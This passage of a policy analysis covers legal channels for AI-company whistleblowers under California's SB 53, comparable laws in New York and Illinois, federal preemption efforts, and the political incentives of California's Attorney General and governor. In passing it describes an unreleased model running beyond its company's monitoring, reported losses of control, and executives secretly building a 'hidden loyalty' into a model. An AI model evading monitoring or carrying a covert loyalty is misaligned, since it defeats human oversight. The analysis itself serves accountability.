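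An insider can also write to the other state directly. Section 1102.5 protects a report to "a government or law enforcement agency" about a violation of law, and nothing in that phrase limits it to California agencies. But outside the company, section 1107.1 protects only reports to the Attorney General and federal authorities. If a safety researcher in San Francisco tells New York's attorney general about a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of law, she probably has no protection under either section. It would be safer for her to tell Bonta and ask him to contact New York.

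### The channels in New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the nearest equivalent to SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press cites reporting that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. The bill's sponsors resisted and kept some stronger provisions on accountability and liability. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York can't use it against anything a company did in 2026.

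The RAISE Act leaves protecting insiders to New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, which is already in force.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Where companies report incidents | Cal OES, usually within 15 days | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
| Who is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law | Covered employees | Employees, former employees and individual contractors |
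| What danger counts | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Who can receive that report | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people in the company | A supervisor or a public body |
| Maximum penalty for the developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
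| Outside audits | Not required | Not required |

New York's protection is much broader. A contractor who tests models, or someone in finance who overhears a plan, could qualify without having to show a catastrophic risk. Section 740 protects reports of legal violations as well as dangers to public health or safety, so it could cover a report of election rigging, which is a crime but would be hard to describe as such a danger.

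In one respect, California's law is better for someone accusing a company's leaders, because a covered employee can go straight to the Attorney General. Under section 740, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. Exceptions include cases where the employee reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence. An engineer who has seen the chief executive order a hidden loyalty could probably rely on that exception, but she might have to defend her decision in court.

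An employee can't choose the better law, because state employment laws generally protect people who work in that state. Two engineers at the same company, one in San Francisco and one in New York, could see the same training file and have different rights. If both are willing to report it, it may be safer for the New York engineer to describe a danger that isn't catastrophic.

Illinois went further than either state on audits. Its SB 315, written by state representative Daniel Didech and passed in 2026, was the first state law to require third-party safety auditors (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). An audit done for Illinois could give Bonta information he doesn't get under SB 53, such as whether an outsider had checked that two officers approved each training run. He would need to get the audit from the company or from Illinois. A company that audits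 the same safeguards nationwide would struggle to argue that the results were irrelevant to California.

Illinois also has a general whistleblower law that protects employees who tell a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since 2025, the state's attorney general has been able to sue employers who retaliate. This could help an engineer who can't afford to sue a large AI company alone.

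The three states' laws will be easier to use together if their requirements stay similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, and also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If a company publishes one framework for the whole country and its chief executive breaks it, a single dated approval record could be evidence in several states. Each attorney general would still have to show that the breach violated their own state's law.

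## Whether federal law could close the California channel

Congress could override most of the duties that SB 53 places on AI companies, but it hadn't done so by early December 2026, and a president can't do it by executive order. The leading bill, as introduced, would probably leave California's whistleblower protections in place, but it would weaken them because employees can't report a company for violating a duty that no longer applies.

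### How federal law overrides state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption. In express preemption, Congress says in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives the example of airlines, whose prices, routes and services states may not regulate. In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for state law, as with radiation safety at nuclear power plants. In conflict preemption, a company can't obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

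None of these is much of a threat to SB 53 yet, because Congress hasn't passed a statute on the safety of frontier models. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and it can't cancel a state statute unless Congress or the Constitution gives the president that power. A federal agency's regulation can override state law, but only if Congress authorised the agency to make it.

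### The executive order and the litigation task force

President Trump turned to an executive order after two attempts to block state AI laws failed in Congress. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That November, House Republicans considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025).

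Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave federal officials several jobs:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to create a task force whose only responsibility is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose or report information.
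- States with laws on the list would lose part of their federal broadband funding, and agencies had to consider withholding other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

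The order names only Colorado's law, but the passage about compelled disclosure could describe SB 53. The grants are probably the most direct threat to the California channel. An agency could require California to sign a binding agreement not to enforce SB 53 while receiving the money, and the Attorney General then couldn't sue a company for breaking the act. An engineer fired for writing to him could still sue her employer, because she would be enforcing the Labor Code herself. California would have good grounds to challenge the condition, since Congress controls federal spending and normally has to state such conditions clearly.

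The two commissions are a smaller threat. The FTC didn't propose its statement until 1 July 2026, more than three months late, and SB 53 doesn't require models to change their answers. The FCC would have to find authority for a disclosure standard in statutes about communications. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has consistently argued that neither the president nor the FTC can eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). On the president's powers, his argument is much stronger than the opposing one.

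The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, an internal memo told it to look for laws that are unconstitutional, burden interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. The task force can sue, but only a court can block the law.

The department's best-known case so far is in Colorado. On 9 April 2026, xAI sued over a state law against discrimination by AI systems, and two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026)). The department argued that the law required racial and other discrimination. SB 53 does not address discrimination, so the department would need a different argument in California. Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement on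 14 May, before any court had ruled. The suit may have hastened that change, although Colorado politicians had been arguing over the law since 2024.

As of early December 2026, no lawsuit or court filing challenging SB 53 was publicly known. A company could have filed one quietly, but a federal case against California's frontier AI law would probably have made the news.

The administration has openly opposed similar laws. In February 2026, a White House office told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill used the same computing threshold as SB 53 and would have required incident reports within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

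### The bills in Congress

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would preempt state AI laws imposing "undue burdens". *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) notes that states would keep their laws of "general applicability", meaning laws that aren't specifically about AI.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026) suggests that this could reach the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft also contained its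 own whistleblower protections.

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. They introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, without the whistleblower protections. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said the bills could be recombined for a floor vote in December.

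The midterm elections changed the bill's prospects by giving Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her revisions. Her new outline, released on 19 November, calls for "floor preemption", which would leave in force state laws that protect people more than the federal act does. She hasn't released the full text.

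Any bill not enacted before the new Congress begins on 3 January would have to start again. A broad ban on state AI laws is unlikely to get through a Democratic Congress. Trump could veto a bill that preserves strong state laws, but a stalemate would leave SB 53 unchanged.

### What would survive a narrow or a broad bill

The June draft is the broad bill here, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced is the narrow one.

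| California law | FRONTIER Act as introduced | June draft | Trahan's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' duties to publish and report | Probably overridden | Probably overridden for three years | Survive where more protective |
| Section 1107.1: reports of catastrophic danger | Probably survives | Uncertain | Probably survives |
| Section 1107.1: reports of SB 53 violations | Survives, with fewer violations to report | Little left to report, even if it survives | Covers the duties that remain |
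| Section 1102.5 | Survives | Survives | Probably survives |
| Unfair Competition Law | Survives, except claims based on overridden duties | Same | Probably survives |

Section 9(b) of the narrow bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing information about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and reporting incidents. The bill doesn't define "new," so California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't new because they were already in force. But the ban on *enforcing* such laws suggests that the sponsors had existing ones in mind. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 as a target, which removes most of the doubt about their purpose.

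The duty to comply with a frontier AI framework is harder to classify. Following a safety rule is different from disclosing it, so a court might strike down California's duty to publish a framework but keep the duty to follow it. A company would argue that legislators never meant one duty to operate without the other.

Section 1107.1 has a good chance of surviving the narrow bill, because the bill's provisions on disclosure and incident reporting cover what "a developer" discloses or reports, and an engineer who accuses her employer isn't speaking for it. The internal reporting channel is a little more vulnerable, because the company must send the engineer monthly updates on its investigation and could claim that these are disclosures about how it manages catastrophic risk.

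The June draft poses a greater risk to section 1107.1, which applies only to frontier developers and so is not a law of general applicability. California would argue that the section regulates how companies treat employees, not how they develop models. That seems the better reading, but companies could reasonably argue that the protections exist only because of how they develop models.

### Protection with less to report

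Take the engineer who found an unreleased model running on computers that her company's monitoring team couldn't see. She can currently report the broken promise in the company's framework as a violation of SB 53. If federal law overrode the duties behind that promise, she would have to show a catastrophic danger or find another law the company had broken.

The FRONTIER Act would partly repair the damage. It would require large developers to publish frameworks and comply with them. A breach would then violate federal law, so section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported one to California's Attorney General. But section 1102.5's trade-secret exception would make it riskier for the engineer to hand over documents.

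For up to a year after the bill's enactment, a company that broke its framework might violate neither law. The bill would give existing companies that year to publish their federal frameworks and start complying with them, but section 9 would take effect immediately. The Unfair Competition Law would still apply if the company had misled its customers about its safeguards.

The Attorney General might gain more from the bill than he lost. By opting in, he could receive reports under the federal act and sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that ignored its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a court counted one violation. The federal definition of a critical safety incident would include any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one was hurt, so OpenAI's 80 admitted losses of control would be much easier to classify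 as critical safety incidents.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power neither California office has. An insider could send the evidence to the Secretary, but the bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to SB 53's, so an order would be hard to justify for a slow takeover by a company's leaders. The Secretary also serves the president, which would matter if the leaders were working with the administration.

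Bonta's existing suit against OpenAI would probably survive both bills, because it relies on general laws. OpenAI could still challenge the relief, because the California Attorney General's Office describes the case as concerning development and testing, the stage at which both bills would restrict the states. It could argue that a court order requiring outside audits or regular incident reports would impose a new obligation that section 9 forbids. An order to secure its testing environments would be easier to defend, since security measures aren't among the three areas.

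Trahan's revision would avoid many of these problems, but somebody would have to decide which state rules are more protective. SB 53's incident-reporting duty usually requires an injury, so the federal version might replace it. SB 53's whistleblower protections would have no federal equivalent that could replace them.

### The exceptions that legislators wrote into SB 53

SB 53's severability clause lets the rest of the act stand if a court strikes down part of it. This should help the whistleblower chapter, which is in a different code from the developers' duties and has its own definition of catastrophic risk. The chapter relies on the other part of the act for its definition of a frontier developer, but a definition imposes no duty, so a court would have little reason to strike it down. Section 5(e) adds that the act doesn't apply "to the extent" that federal law preempts it, which supports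 removing individual duties rather than the whole act.

Federal officials could narrow SB 53 without Congress or a judge, because section 5(d) makes the act yield to federal contracts with which it "strictly conflicts". If a defence agency hired a company to adapt a model, and the contract forbade the company to tell anyone outside the project about the work, the company would have a strong argument for leaving the project out of its summaries to Cal OES.

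The company might also argue that the contract lets it silence employees, since the exception covers the whole act, including the Labor Code chapter. That argument is weaker, because a duty of secrecy binding the company doesn't necessarily require it to fire someone who talks to the Attorney General, and the word "strictly" suggests that a court should look for a way to honour both the contract and the act. The exception doesn't affect section 1102.5, which isn't part of the act. Federal secrecy law may also restrict what an employee on a classified project can tell California, regardless of the contract, so she should get legal advice before sending anything.

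The provision on federal incident-reporting rules is much less drastic. Cal OES chooses whether to accept a federal standard, and it must withdraw its approval if the standard is no longer good enough. Under SB 53 as enacted, a developer that opts for an approved standard and then fails to meet it has violated the act. An employee could therefore report that failure just as she could report a missed deadline under the state's own rules.

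### Interstate commerce and compelled speech

A company could also challenge SB 53 directly under the Constitution. Courts have long read Congress's power over interstate commerce as a limit on state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden them excessively. xAI used this argument against Colorado's law, objecting that it applied to any system that affected even one resident, wherever the company had built it.

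The leading case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), favours California. The US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs affected. Under that ruling, a state law that treats local and outside businesses alike isn't invalid just because it changes how people do business elsewhere. SB 53 treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco, and writing safety documents costs little compared with training a frontier model.

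SB 53's one weak point is that its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention California, whereas the pork law applied to sales in the state. A company with no staff, computers or customers in California might persuade a court that the act can't apply to it. Even then, the act would still bind OpenAI, because the severability clause covers individual applications as well as provisions.

Compelled speech is the more serious objection. The First Amendment limits a state's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with Twitter's owner against a California law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because it thought the state was demanding opinions on controversial subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also in 2024, the same court blocked a requirement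 that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content.

An AI company would argue that a forecast of catastrophe is also a contested opinion. The Attorney General would reply that those cases concerned people's lawful speech, while SB 53's disclosures concern weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. He has a good case on incident reports, which record events, and a less certain one on risk assessments, which require judgement. Companies mostly choose what their frameworks contain, which helps his case.

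In December 2025, xAI challenged another California law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. The trade-secret argument would be weaker against SB 53, because a company can redact trade secrets from the documents it publishes and sends its internal-use summaries confidentially.

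A court that accepted the speech objection would probably strike down some reporting duties but leave the ban on retaliation in place, since forbidding a company to punish an employee doesn't make the company say anything. As with preemption, the employee would still be protected but would have fewer violations to report.

### One national rule or several state ones

Supporters of preemption mostly cite costs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Using its own assumptions, it estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Matt Schruers, who leads the association, also argues that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States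 Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

These arguments are stronger against state AI laws in general than against SB 53, because a company with the money to train a frontier model can also afford to track separate deadlines in California, New York and Illinois.

A stronger argument for a national rule is that a catastrophe wouldn't be confined to California. Even Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The National Governors Association wants the federal government to oversee national and international risks while states govern how people use AI (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Under that division, most of what SB 53 covers would be a federal responsibility.

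But Congress hasn't yet passed a replacement for the states' AI laws, and the states' best argument is that it shouldn't remove those laws until it does. Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter in June 2026 opposing a three-year freeze. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, told Roll Call (2026) that the June draft would turn the current floor on state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". State attorneys general of both parties have objected too. Forty wrote to Congress against the ten-year moratorium in May 2025, and 36 opposed the next attempt that November. They had an interest in the outcome, since preemption would take away laws they enforce, but Republicans who signed were opposing their own party's president.

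Another reason to keep state laws for now, according to Ziosi and colleagues, is that California's experience can give Congress evidence. Very little of that evidence is available yet.

### Whether a federal whistleblower law could take over

The closest candidate for such a federal law is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger from AI. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

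For someone who suspects a power grab, the bill would be better than SB 53 in two ways. It would protect contractors who test models and researchers who have already resigned. It would also cover dangers to national security, a category that fits a chief executive's secret control over a military model much better than a test based on deaths or property damage. But the bill is meant to give insiders a safe route to the federal government, so an employee who wanted to write to Bonta would need to check that the final text protected reports to a state official.

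The FRONTIER Act would create a federal reporting system open to anyone but would not protect employees who use it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, objects that any employee could tell the government what they had seen but "just can't keep their job afterward". This overstates the risk in California, where sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 both protect some reports to federal authorities and would probably survive the bill. The criticism is fairer in states with weaker employment laws. The post recommends restoring the June draft's whistleblower provisions, which covered the whole industry, had no expiry date and gave employees rights they couldn't sign away.

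## The political position of an elected Attorney General

Rob Bonta won another term as Attorney General on 3 November 2026 and sued OpenAI 13 days later. AI companies and their staff appear to have given his campaign very little. They gave far more to support governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who will control Cal OES. Either man's political interests could affect what his office does with an insider's report, but neither the donations nor the timing of the lawsuit proves that they have.

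### Who won, and what they have said about AI

Bonta, a Democrat, beat Republican Michael Gates by about 63.7% to 36.2%, according to IBTimes UK's *Filipino American Rob Bonta Wins California AG Race* (2026). Officials have until 11 December to certify the result. This will be Bonta's last term, because California allows an Attorney General only two full terms. In the governor's race, Becerra, also a Democrat, had 59.3% of the early count against Republican Steve Hilton (KTVU's *Xavier Becerra elected as California's next governor, AP projects*). Both men's terms begin on 4 January 2027.

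As governor, Becerra will be able to replace the director of Cal OES but not Attorney General Bonta, who can't give Cal OES orders. An insider whose report one office ignores may therefore do better with the other. The two offices aren't completely independent, though, because the governor proposes the budget for Bonta's department. Becerra also knows that department well because he ran it from 2017 to 2021.

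In September, Bonta called AI "a top priority for our office" and said he was looking very closely at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*. He also supported the idea of a kill switch for dangerous models. But AI wasn't among the main themes of his campaign, which CBS News' *California attorney general race pits Rob Bonta against Michael Gates* lists as gun violence, consumer protection and reproductive rights.

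Becerra has been vaguer. His spokesman promised that Becerra would make sure the state's AI safety laws were "actively enforced", but didn't answer when asked whether he would adopt the recommendations Newsom had ordered, including on kill switches (Jefferson Public Radio's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026)). In August, Becerra suggested that California could buy shares in AI companies so that everyone gained from the technology, then told reporters he wasn't committed to the idea (Jefferson Public Radio's *Xavier Becerra gets to play it safe* (2026)). If the state bought shares, Cal OES would be reviewing incident reports from companies the state partly owned.

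Neither man is known to have said what he would do about company leaders who used AI to seize power.

### Reasons to be tough and reasons to be lenient

Suing an unpopular company can win an Attorney General publicity and votes. In a Pew survey cited by the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), 58% of US adults were concerned that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI. But the company or its investors can pay for an opponent's advertising, and the state's budget benefits when the industry does well.

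Ambition could make Bonta more or less willing to take on an AI company. His last three predecessors, Jerry Brown, Kamala Harris and Becerra, all went on to higher office. A famous case would help Bonta do the same, but so would wealthy donors. Jim Ross, a consultant who ran one of Newsom's early campaigns, argued in The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom had big plans to regulate AI. Trump said* (2025) that Newsom would need money from AI executives to run for president. Newsom still signed SB 53 two months later.

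These explanations are worth testing because they predict different things. An Attorney General who mainly wants votes would act when voters are paying attention. If he fears donors, there should be donors or opponents for him to fear, and he would be gentler with companies that donate than with those that don't.

### Money in the Attorney General's race

AI money posed little threat to Bonta in 2026. He raised $3.37 million and Gates $1.88 million, according to state filings up to 9 October in CalMatters' *Direct Contributions to Candidates* (2026). Outside groups reported spending only about $23,000 to support Bonta, and none of them was a committee set up to influence AI policy.

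Unions made 17 of the 20 largest itemised gifts to Bonta in the mid-2026 list in Transparency USA's *Rob Bonta*, and none of the other three came from an AI company. At least one smaller gift came from someone in the industry. Michel Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, provided $803.02 worth of catering for a fundraiser in November 2025 (Transparency USA's *Contribution Details*), about 0.02% of what Bonta raised.

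He also had about $17.9 million in the bank, more than five times what he raised for this race. With that much money and a comfortable lead, he didn't need AI donors to win. California lets candidates move campaign money to a race for another office, so he could also use the balance to start a campaign for something else.

AI companies give more to the national associations that help elect each party's attorneys general. *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (Moore, 2026) found from federal tax filings that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon gave the two associations more than $2 million between the start of 2025 and mid-2026. In the second quarter of 2026, Google gave each association $250,000, Meta gave each $200,000 and Amazon gave each $125,000. These matching gifts look more like an attempt to stay on good terms with whoever wins than support for one side. None of this money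 went directly to Bonta's campaign, but he could benefit from the Democratic association's help and might want to keep its donors happy.

### Money around the next governor

Becerra's campaign and the outside groups supporting him had taken in $48.8 million by 3 September, compared with $18.8 million for Hilton, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Becerra backers with business in Sacramento spend tens of millions* (2026). Meta gave nearly $1.2 million to groups backing Becerra. His spokesman said he wouldn't consider contributions when making policy.

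Becerra also received money from people who want stricter rules. A committee sponsored by Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, gave him $39,200 (CalMatters' *Direct Contributions* (2026)). Paviour reports in *Anthropic employees donate $470K to Xavier Becerra in California primary's final weeks* that a dozen Anthropic employees gave him about $470,000 late in the primary. That averages about $39,000 each, close to the individual limit of $39,200 per election.

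Many technology investors first preferred another Democrat, San Jose mayor Matt Mahan, who finished sixth in the primary. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Snap co-founder Evan Spiegel then each gave Becerra the maximum contribution (Washington Examiner's *Tech billionaires line up behind Xavier Becerra in California governor race* (2026)). Becerra's opponent, Hilton, received $78,400 from venture capitalist Tim Draper and $39,200 from Google co-founder Sergey Brin.

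Late donations to a likely winner are weak evidence that the donors put him in office. *Becerra prepares to take helm as governor with few political debts* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites Republican strategist Rob Stutzman, who said that many groups didn't support Becerra until he looked inevitable, so he doesn't owe them much. Donors may still expect him to take their calls. An insider considering a report to Cal OES has more reason to think about this money than one writing to Bonta, because the Cal OES director works for the governor.

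Anthropic gave Democrats another $900,000 days before the election, according to a state filing described in Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic's $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026). The state party received $525,000, and the rest went to county parties and groups working to raise turnout. A party spokeswoman said the money would help elect Democrats "up and down the ballot", which would include Bonta and Becerra.

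### Committees for and against AI regulation

AI companies and investors also fund political committees, which can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

| Committee | Main funders | Position on AI regulation | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | One national approach instead of separate state laws | Congress |
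| Public First | Anthropic, which pledged $20 million | Stricter oversight | Congress |
| Meta California | Meta, $20 million | Supports candidates open to AI innovation | State offices |
| California Leads | Mostly Meta and Google; spent $17 million | Says it advocates no particular issue | State Legislature |
| Grow California | Draper and cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen; spent $24 million | Says it advocates no particular issue | State Legislature |

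Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million, Moore reports. On the other side, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and five other Anthropic employees gave it more than $2 million (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*).

These committees mostly stayed out of the Attorney General's race, but they could easily have changed it. In one Assembly district covering parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties, interest groups spent $9.2 million before the June primary to help Mark Pulido and attack Ada Briceño, a labour leader. Most of that came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *More moderate Democrats are heading to California's legislature* (2026). Bonta and Gates together raised only $5.25 million for a statewide race. An Attorney General planning another campaign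 would know how much the industry can spend against one candidate.

The spending doesn't always work. Most of the industry's preferred candidates fell short in June (KQED's *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results*), but almost all of the Democrats its committees backed for the Legislature won in November. Political scientist David McCuan told Jefferson Public Radio that the spending backfired in one northern district by making the opposing candidate better known.

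### What the industry is worth to the state

The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. It describes the total as about 90% of all US venture capital and as three times what every other state combined attracted. Both comparisons can't be right, since 90% would be nine times as much as the rest of the country.

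Some venture capital becomes state tax revenue when companies pay their staff and when employees and investors sell shares at a profit. The Los Angeles Times reported that the investment had helped turn a projected state deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. The surplus may not last, as Democratic strategist Steven Maviglio told the same newspaper in November that Becerra faced "billion-dollar deficits on the horizon". If he is right, the state will have even more reason to worry about losing a large AI company.

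The fiscal pressure is stronger on Becerra than on Bonta, because the governor has to propose a budget and the Attorney General doesn't. A lawsuit can also bring in money. California expects at least $1.5 billion over ten years from the Meta settlement, so leniency toward a company isn't always the cheapest choice for the state.

The incentive to protect revenue would probably be weakest in a case limited to one executive. Removing a chief executive's access to a model need not stop the company from hiring, raising money or paying taxes, while shutting down its best model could stop all three. An Attorney General worried about the economy might therefore be more willing to seek the narrower order, which a judge is also more likely to grant.

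### Comparing the incentives with what Bonta did

Bonta announced his investigation of OpenAI and his subpoena before the election, when voters could give him credit for them, but he filed the suit afterwards. If votes had been his main concern, he would probably have sued in October, as eight other states' attorneys general did.

Waiting until after the election fits better with a fear of well-funded opponents. But Bonta had already publicly challenged OpenAI by then, and he had a large lead, plenty of money and no AI committee spending against him. A more ordinary explanation for the delay is that his lawyers probably needed time to see what OpenAI would hand over. They sent the September subpoena only five weeks before election day, and part of their complaint is about how the company responded to it.

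Almost any date would have looked political to someone. Critics could have called an October suit an election stunt, and they can say he waited until November to avoid offending donors before the vote. To learn why he waited, an outsider would need to know when the lawyers on the case recommended suing and whether anyone told them to delay. Records that would show this are probably confidential.

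The donations are just as hard to interpret:

| Date | Donation | Bonta's dealings with the company |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI gives $75,000 to the Democratic attorneys general's association | He was reviewing its restructuring and reached an agreement in October |
| March 2026 | OpenAI gives the association $125,000 more | He took no known action on an SB 53 complaint from February, but sued over other conduct in November |
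| May 2026 | xAI gives the association $25,000 | He was already investigating xAI and defending a state law it had challenged |
| Days before the November election | Anthropic gives $900,000 to Democratic committees and turnout groups | He had said in September that he was looking closely at the company, but isn't known to have sued it |

Bonta sued OpenAI even though it had given the association $200,000 in total. The 2025 agreement, the unanswered SB 53 complaint from February and the absence of a suit against Anthropic could suggest that donations buy leniency, but each has another possible explanation. The agreement included real concessions, Bonta's staff may have found the complaint weak, and Anthropic hasn't had an incident as well known as the attack on Hugging Face.

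A fairer test would compare companies that behaved similarly but donated different amounts, but there are too few frontier developers for that. Even a clear pattern wouldn't show whether donations affect investigations, because companies may donate most when they expect to be investigated.

Concern for the state's economy could explain why Bonta made OpenAI promise to stay in California and hasn't asked a court to stop it from training models. But he can also supervise the company more easily if it stays in the state, and a judge would be unlikely to grant a complete ban on training. The suit is at least some evidence against the idea that the state's finances protect the largest AI companies from legal action.

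### Research on elected and appointed officials

Voters choose the attorney general in 43 states. In the other seven, the governor, the legislature or the state's highest court does. The two groups are hard to compare because seven states is a small sample and those states differ from the rest in many other ways. Appointed attorneys general do take on large technology companies. Those of New Jersey and Tennessee, for example, helped lead the investigation of Meta.

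Research on utility regulators gives some idea of how elections affect officials. In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate compared electricity prices in US states over time and found that elected regulators favored consumers more than appointed ones did. They argued that voters choose a governor on other issues, so the industry gets more of what it wants from a regulator the governor appoints, whereas electricity prices are the main issue when voters elect the regulator directly.

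Californians elect their Attorney General on many issues at once. Bonta's campaign emphasised his fights with the Trump administration, which he sued for the 100th time in October. Probably few people voted for or against him because of AI. By Besley and Coate's reasoning, the industry can therefore influence the Attorney General more easily than it could influence a separately elected AI regulator.

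In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), political scientists Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon studied 22,095 criminal cases from the 1990s and found that elected trial judges in Pennsylvania gave harsher sentences as their next election approached. This suggests that an election can change how an official applies the law, at least in cases that voters might hear about. That pressure may not apply to a confidential report from an AI employee, since voters won't know if the Attorney General ignores it.

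Neither study measured the effect of donations. The judges also faced another election for the same job, while Bonta can't seek another term as Attorney General. He might be freer from January onward to ignore voters and donors, or he might start thinking about running for a different office.

### What this means for an insider

Suppose an engineer at each of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic reports, with equally good evidence, that the company's chief executive has ordered a hidden loyalty built into a model.

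The OpenAI engineer would be reporting to an office that is already suing the company. Lawyers there know OpenAI's systems and would probably read the report quickly. They might also be tempted to use it mainly to support their case about unsafe testing, so she should explain why the hidden loyalty is a separate danger that may need a separate court order.

xAI has sued Bonta, and he is investigating xAI. He may be keen to act on the second engineer's report, but the company would call any new case retaliation. Records that a judge can check would help answer that, and a report that sticks to dates and files would be more useful than one that attacks the chief executive's politics.

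The Anthropic engineer may worry that the state will go easy on a company that supported SB 53 and gives money to Democrats. There is no evidence that the state has done so, but she has good reason to make her report hard to ignore. Officials who think of Anthropic as the responsible company may also want more proof before believing it.

A company's donations are a poor guide to which of its people have political allies. OpenAI's president funds Leading the Future, while a few OpenAI employees gave $245,000 to a rival committee that supports safety rules, according to Moore. OpenAI says employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI", Mission Local reported. A report accusing one executive could even please others at the same company.

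Engineers who distrust Bonta can also report to a federal authority, which answers to a president from the other party. Sending the report to both offices would make it harder for one official to suppress it for political reasons, but more people would know who wrote it. If the report concerns a violation of law, they could also send it to Cal OES, under Becerra, or to a district attorney.

### Who can check the Attorney General

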